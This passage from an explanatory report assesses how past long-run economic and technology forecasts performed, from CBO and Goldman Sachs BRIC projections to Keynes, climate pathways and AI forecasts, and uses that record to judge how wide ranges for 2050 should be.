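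The figure a planner should use depends on the decision. Someone valuing a share in the whole economy's future output would want the mean, but a pensions minister who budgeted for the mean of 149 would be short of money in 24 of the 27 ordinary scenarios, because the extra revenue comes almost entirely from a future with only a 5% chance of happening.

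## How past long-run projections of output and technology turned out

Today's forecasts for 2050 can't be checked for another 24 years, but older forecasts can. Population projections have been fairly accurate over similar periods, at least for people of working age. Projections of output and technology have been less accurate. Their record is also harder to judge, because many of them depended on conditions that did not hold, and people mostly remember the ones that went badly wrong.

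### How to score a long-run projection

An error looks much smaller in yearly growth than in the final level. The Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse extended the growth forecasts of 2008 and found that China's output in 2021 was only 83% of the result. That is a miss of 17% in the level, but only about 1.4 percentage points a year over 13 years. The level matters to someone who has to pay pensions out of that year's output. The yearly rate is better for comparing projections of different lengths. The two are related roughly as follows:

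| Error in yearly growth | Error in the level after 5 years | After 10 years | After 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2.5% | 5% | 13% |
| 1 point | 5% | 10% | 27% |
| 2 points | 10% | 22% | 61% |

The mean error of a set of projections (the average of projected minus actual values) shows whether the forecaster tends to project too high or too low. The root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, shows how far off a typical projection was. A forecaster who is two points too high one year and two points too low the next has a mean error of zero and a root mean square error of two.

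A miss of one point may be good or bad, depending on how hard the question was. The usual test is to compare the projection with a naive rule, such as "growth will continue at its recent rate":

**skill = 1 − (projection's error)² ÷ (naive rule's error)²**

A perfect projection scores 1, and one that does no better than the naive rule scores 0.

The trustees of US Social Security passed this test with an assumption that looked much too low at the time. The Washington think tank CEPR (2000) pointed out that they assumed long-run productivity growth of 1.3% a year, although productivity had grown by 2.6% a year from 1996 to 1999. Growth stayed high until about 2005 but averaged only 1.4% from 2006 to 2022, according to CBO (2023), the Congressional Budget Office's review of its own forecasting record. Over the whole period from 2000 to 2022, it averaged roughly 1.8% a year. The trustees were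 0.5 points too low, and the naive rule would have been 0.8 points too high, so their skill score is 1 − 0.5² ÷ 0.8² = 0.61. Their real error was probably smaller, because they used a broader measure of productivity that usually grows more slowly.

The trustees could do this without special insight. The American Academy of Actuaries explains that their assumptions generally lag behind events because nobody can tell at first whether a change is a fluctuation or a trend. In this case the lag kept them from treating a temporary boom as a trend.

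A conditional forecast is harder to score when its condition fails. CBO must assume that current law will continue, so its early 2009 growth forecast left out a stimulus package that Congress passed weeks later. Private forecasters had expected a stimulus and included it. It would be unfair to score the two forecasts in the same way, because only the private forecasters were trying to predict policy.

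A projection can look accurate because its errors cancel out, and the best remedy is to run it again with the conditions that actually occurred. Suppose a projection for the invented country assumes that the workforce will shrink by 0.5% a year up to 2050 and output per hour will grow by 1.5%, but the actual rates are 0.3% and 0.9%. The projected GDP turns out 10% too high. With the actual workforce, it would have been 15% too high, so the population error offset about a third of the productivity error.

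Most old forecasts can't be assessed even this well. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How feasible is long-range forecasting*, a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters rarely stated how confident they were and that there was usually no naive rule to compare their forecasts with.

Selective memory can also distort judgments of past forecasts, because people tend to repeat the striking failures and forget the dull forecasts that came true. In 1961, the economist Paul Samuelson's textbook gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the US economy by the 1980s, and people still repeat the story because the forecast was so wrong. A fair assessment of forecasters uses a complete set of forecasts, such as all those an agency has published or those for every country in a database.

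### American forecasts since 1976

CBO's review covers every winter forecast the agency has made since 1976. For five-year forecasts of yearly growth in real output from 1979 to 2018, the errors were:

| Forecaster | Mean error, points a year | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | +0.2 | 1.1 |
| The president's administration | +0.5 | 1.2 |
| Average of about 50 private forecasters | +0.1 | 1.0 |

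All three sets of forecasts tended to be too high, the administration's most of all. CBO's typical error in yearly growth was smaller over five years (1.1 percentage points) than over two (1.3 points), partly because a recession and the recovery from it tend to offset each other. These errors still add up over time, putting the level of output off by about 2.6% after two years and 5.5% after five.

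Lasting errors came from changes in the productivity trend. US output per hour outside farming grew by 2.8% a year for 25 years before 1974, then by about 1.5% a year until the mid-1990s. It grew by more than 3% a year for nearly a decade from 1997, and by 1.4% a year from 2006 to 2022. The table shows what a forecaster would have projected by extending the old trend each time.

| Starting year | Old trend | Growth that followed | Projected output per hour at the end of the new trend |
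|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 2.8% | 1.5% for about 22 years | 32% too high |
| 1997 | 1.5% | 3% or more for about 9 years | at least 12% too low |
| 2006 | 3% or more | 1.4% for 17 years | at least 30% too high |

Forecasters anticipated none of these changes, and CBO still can't fully explain the last one. Each changed growth by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points a year. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could add 1.5 points a year over a decade of widespread adoption, which is about as large as the biggest shifts since the Second World War.

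This record helps in judging the current disagreement between the White House and CBO. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects that real GDP will grow by 3.0% a year over the 11-year budget window. CBO (2026) projects that potential output will grow by 2.1% a year until 2030 and 1.8% from 2031 to 2036. After 11 years, the economy would be about 12% larger under the White House projection than under CBO's. Administrations have usually been only 0.3 points a year more optimistic than CBO, less than a third of the current gap. Part of the gap arises because the administration assumes that Congress will adopt the president's policies, and CBO does not.

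Projections of pension finances depend on all these assumptions, and they have failed sooner than projections of any single one. Huston (2023) writes in *Social Security*, a report for Congress, that lawmakers expected the 1977 reform to balance the system for about 50 years. In 1980 the trustees warned that the main fund would be unable to pay full benefits by early 1982. After another reform in 1983, the trustees projected balance until 2058, but by 2023 they expected the money to run out in 2034.

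### Goldman Sachs and the BRICs

In 2003 Goldman Sachs published projections to 2050 for Brazil, Russia, India and China, the BRICs. MoneyWeek's *Emerging markets* lists many of the dates in those projections, and some can now be checked.

| Projection made in 2003 | What happened |
|---|---|
| China's GDP passes Japan's in 2015 | It did so in 2010 |
| Brazil's GDP passes Italy's in 2025 | It did so in 2010, but was behind again in 2022 |
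| Russia's GDP passes Italy's in 2018 and France's in 2024 | In 2022 it was ahead of Italy and behind France |
| The four produce 22% of world GDP in dollars in 2020 | They produced about 24% |

How accurate Goldman Sachs's projections for Brazil, Russia, India and China appear depends on when they are judged. Goldman Sachs (2005) reported that all four countries were growing faster than it had projected. By 2008 their combined GDP was about 75% above the projected path, according to Brazil Global's *BRIC predictions score board* (2011). Jim O'Neill, who coined the acronym BRIC, wrote that his only regret was not having been bolder. Most of the excess over the projected path has since disappeared. Part of it had come from rising currencies and commodity prices, not from higher output.

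The bank published bolder projections for 70 economies in 2011, and Daly and Gedminas (2022), in *The Path to 2075*, compared them with the outcome. From 2010 to 2019, growth fell short of the projections by an average of 0.6 percentage points a year, which left GDP about 5% lower than projected after nine years. The United States and China matched their projections and India slightly beat its own, while Russia, Brazil and the rest of Latin America did much worse. Daly and Gedminas found no clear pattern in the misses, except that countries whose export prices fell did worse on average.

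The projections from before the boom have held up better than those Goldman made at its height. The risk in Latin America was already known. Tooze, in *BRICs twenty years on*, notes that the 2003 projections were conditional, and that the bank had tested its method on earlier decades and seen that the region had disappointed before.

### Fast growth rarely lasts

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, tested the habit of projecting recent growth forward by measuring how well growth per person in one decade predicted growth in the next, using data for up to 142 countries. From the 1950s to the 2000s, the correlation between neighbouring decades was between 0.24 and 0.36. Between decades 20 years apart, it was 0.15 or about zero. Growth in one decade explained at most 13% of the differences in growth between countries in the next.

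This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. As a rule of thumb:

**expected growth ≈ world average + 0.25 × (recent growth − world average)**

If the world average is 2%, a country that has been growing at 6% should be expected to grow at about 3%. Over 24 years, 6% growth multiplies income by 4.0 and 3% growth by 2.0. The OECD's model uses a different method but gives nearly the same answer, because the effect of its momentum term shrinks by about 70% in ten years.

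Pritchett and Summers examined China, whose income per head had been growing by about 9% a year. If growth had continued at its recent rate, the economy would have expanded from $8.9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033. Their simplest regression gives growth per person of 2.3% + 0.205 × 9%, or about 4.1% a year, for the following decade. According to official Chinese figures, the actual rate from 2013 to 2023 was about 5.6%. The regression missed by 1.5 percentage points and extrapolation by 3.4, which gives the regression a skill score of about 0.8 relative to extrapolation.

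A 2012 projection for China by the World Bank and a Chinese government research centre did better still. It had output per worker growing by 8.3% a year to 2015, then 7.1% to 2020 and 6.2% to 2025. Official statistics imply roughly 7.9%, 6% and 6%, so the projected level was about 9% too high after 15 years. Many economists think those statistics overstate growth, in which case the miss was larger. A poor country far behind the leader can grow fast for longer than the average country, as South Korea and Taiwan did. The regression can't allow for this because it treats China as an average case. But the World Bank's projection also included a slowdown, unlike the projections that went furthest wrong.

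In June 1992 the Japanese government adopted a five-year plan that assumed real growth of about 3.5% a year, but the economy grew by about 1.5% a year. Extending the 3.5% assumption to 2016 would have produced a GDP projection nearly twice the actual figure, because growth over those 24 years averaged only about 0.9% a year. The economists Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott calculated in 2002 that growth in total factor productivity had fallen from 2.4% a year in 1983–1991 to 0.2% in 1991–2000, a drop about as large as the plan's error. The average working week also shortened from 44 hours to 40. Ageing had little to do with the plan's failure, because Japan's working-age population did not peak until 1995.

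### Five climate pathways and one outcome

The five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are meant to cover very different futures. Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, compared the pathways' growth rates for 2005 to 2020 with data for 2005 to 2017. Population growth was close to the projections, but in every region of the world GDP per person grew more slowly than in any of the five pathways.

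Excluding 2008 and 2009, the years of the financial crisis, nearly eliminates the error in rich countries but makes little difference in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. The errors in developing regions were about one to three percentage points a year over 12 years, enough to make projected income per head 13% to 43% too high. Burgess and colleagues point to events such as the Arab Spring, the war in Syria and Venezuela's inflation. These events could not have been predicted in detail, but some region is likely to have a disaster of that size in any 12-year period.

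The five pathways missed the same outcome partly because they all took their growth up to 2018 from International Monetary Fund forecasts and diverged only later. Those forecasts have been too high on average, since growth tends to fall further in recessions than it rises in booms. A model that leaves out crises will therefore tend to overestimate growth even if its trend is right.

Buhaug and Vestby (2019), in *On growth projections in the shared socioeconomic pathways*, criticised the pathways for assuming that poor countries catch up and that growth suffers no major disruptions. They concluded that the range of projections is too narrow and its lower end too optimistic. Growth shortfalls are also hard to make up. By Burgess and colleagues' formula, a region that grew one percentage point a year below its projection for 15 years would have to exceed it by 0.75 points a year for the next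 20 to return to the path by 2040. Burgess, Langendorf and Moyer (2023), in *Multidecadal dynamics project slow 21st-century economic growth and income convergence*, expect slower growth than most of the pathways do.

### Errors in people and errors in productivity

When Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility began work in 2010, it expected growth in output per hour to return to about 2% a year, and it kept expecting a recovery until it cut its forecast sharply in 2017. The actual rate has been about ½%, so the error, as in the climate pathways and Japan, did not come from population.

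The American record is more mixed. In the mid-2010s CEPR's *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP* compared CBO's estimate of potential output at the time with the one it had made ten years before. The newer estimate of the hours people could be expected to work was 8.7% lower, which took about 0.43 percentage points a year off growth in business output. Slower growth in capital took off another 0.37 points. The missing hours came largely from people of prime working age who had left the labour force, so the error was in the share employed in the four-number identity, and a population projection would not have shown it.

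Population projections for countries that rely on migrants may be less reliable than the record of older projections implies, as the recent cuts to migration assumptions in Britain and the United States suggest.

### Keynes's fifteen hours

Part of the best-known long-run forecast in economics came true, and part did not. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which implies growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. With four years to go, income per person is about four and a half times its 1930 level in Britain and more than seven times in the United States. Keynes wrote at the start of the Great Depression, when extending the recent trend would have given a very inaccurate forecast.

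Keynes also made the wider prediction that humanity would be close to solving its economic problem, provided there were "no important wars and no important increase in population". The Second World War began nine years after he wrote, and the world's population has since quadrupled. His income forecast held even though neither condition was met, which suggests that it depended less on them than he thought.

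Keynes also expected a working week of about 15 hours. Germans work fewer hours than people in almost any other rich country, but German workers still average about 26 a week over the year. The average across all German adults is closer to his figure, at about 17 hours, because young people now study for longer and old people retire. Keynes foresaw how much more people would be able to produce, but he assumed they would take much more of the gain as free time than they have.

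AI projections also depend on assumed working hours. The table for the invented country assumes that each worker continues to work 1,700 hours a year until 2050. At 15 hours a week, the country's GDP would be about $445 billion instead of $970 billion, with the same technology.

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made a similar mistake in *The Year 2000* (1967), a book of scenarios and forecasts from an American research institute. They projected that US income per person would nearly triple between 1965 and 2000. It grew by a factor of about 2.3, because productivity slowed in the 1970s. In one of their scenarios, Americans worked about 1,100 hours a year, compared with an actual figure of around 1,800.

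*The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener (1967), listed a hundred technical innovations as very likely before 2000. In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel judge the whole list, so the results don't depend on which forecasts are quoted. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications were right. Costs in those fields had been falling steadily for years, so the forecasters could extend a trend, while in other fields they had to guess at breakthroughs.

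### Computers in the 1990s and AI since 2022

Correctly predicting the spread of computers was not enough to predict productivity growth. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth picked up ten years later, some 16 years after IBM released its first personal computer. CBO attributes the acceleration to faster technical progress, especially in information technology, and to heavy investment by firms. By 2001 the agency had raised its long-term projections of labour and productivity growth by 0.3 points (CEPR, 2001), but five years later the boom was over.

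If AI followed the same timetable from the release of ChatGPT, its effect would not appear in the statistics until around 2038 and would fade around 2047. If growth in output per hour in the invented country doubled from 1.5% to 3% for those nine years, GDP in 2050 would be about $1,107 billion, 14% above the baseline. The timetable may well be shorter for AI, since people are adopting it much faster than they adopted the personal computer.

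Forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too cautious. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%.

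AI researchers have also revised their forecasts. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. A forecast that moves 13 years between surveys a year apart probably still has a large error.

Forecasts of AI's effect on output cannot yet be tested. Acemoglu's forecast gain of 0.66% over ten years, spread evenly, would be about 0.2% by now, far too little to see in national accounts. Goldman Sachs expects the effect on US GDP to begin in 2027. CBO's typical five-year error, 1.1 points a year, is larger than almost every published estimate of AI's yearly contribution, so GDP figures alone could not show which estimate is right for a long time. Data on particular industries, firms or workers, like the Bank of Korea's survey, would provide a better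 test.

Radiology is an early case in which a forecaster who knew exactly how good AI would become could still have got the number of jobs wrong. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would outperform them within five years. Software has since become very good at many narrow tasks in reading scans, but in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. The forecast failed mainly because radiologists do more than read scans, and because cheaper scans led doctors to order more of them.

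### What experts could predict 25 years ahead

Few studies have scored long-range forecasts that came with probabilities. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) did so in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using forecasts that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants gave the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that particular borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Within 25 years, these changes had happened in 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases.

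The researchers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

| Average Brier score over all horizons | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.034 | 0.097 |
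| Other participants | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| A rule that always gives the average frequency | about 0.08 | 0.128 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons made more accurate forecasts than the other participants and the simple rules, and their lead over the rules was wide at 10 and 25 years. Specialists on borders were no more accurate than other participants, though both groups did better than a forecast based on the average frequency. That forecast had an unfair advantage, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the average. In both subjects, accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

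The study is small, with 13 participants in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997. All the nuclear events were declarations by India, Pakistan and North Korea. Still, the study shows that some kinds of question can be forecast 25 years ahead. Experts did best on events that needed years of visible preparation, such as building a weapons programme. In that respect, these events are more like the size of the 2050 workforce than the growth of productivity. In Tetlock's earlier work on horizons of one to five years, experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation for economic indicators.

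Tetlock and colleagues also explain a calculation that people often get wrong. If an event has probability *f* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is:

**1 − (1 − f)^T**

US productivity growth changed trend three times in the 49 years from 1974 to 2022, which implies about a 6% chance of a change in any one year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more change before 2050 is 1 − 0.94²⁴, or nearly 80%. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three events. But most baseline projections keep productivity growth constant for 24 years, which has rarely happened since 1974.

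### Past errors and today's ranges

CBO's record can be used to make a rough estimate of how wide a range for 2050 should be. If its five-year errors were independent, they would partly cancel over 24 years, and the typical error in average growth would fall from 1.1 points to 1.1 ÷ √(24 ÷ 5), or about 0.5. If the same error persisted throughout, it would stay at 1.1. Productivity trends have lasted between 9 and 22 years, so the right figure is probably between 0.5 and 1.1 points.

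| | Points of yearly growth either side of the middle | Level in 2050 if the middle is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Past US errors, if independent | 0.5 | 89 to 113 |
| Past US errors, if persistent | 1.1 | 77 to 130 |
| Published projections of US GDP per person | 0.6 | 87 to 115 |
| Published projections for advanced economies | 0.4 | 91 to 110 |
| The 27-scenario grid | 1.0 | 79 to 127 |

US growth has about a 23% chance of falling outside the range of published projections that Liu and McKibbin collected if errors are independent, and about a 58% chance if they are persistent. These figures assume that errors are roughly bell-shaped and that the middle of the range is the right centre. Readers who treat the lowest and highest projections as the limits of what could happen will therefore be too confident. The narrower range for advanced economies as a group is easier to defend, because a surplus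 in one country can offset a shortfall in another.

Projections for poorer countries are less prone to cover too narrow a range. Those for India run from 1.4% to 7.0% growth a year, which is wide enough even by the standard of Pritchett and Summers, who put the usual spread of growth rates between countries at about two percentage points either side of the average. Their regression, applied to India's growth from 2000 to 2019, gives about 3.3% a year, and the published projections average 4.3%. Over 24 years, the higher rate would make Indians about 26% richer than the lower one.

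The historical errors can't show how far the upper end of the range should extend, because they come from decades in which US productivity growth never stayed much above 3% for long. The economists surveyed in 2026 put the top of their range for rapid AI progress at GDP growth of 7% a year.
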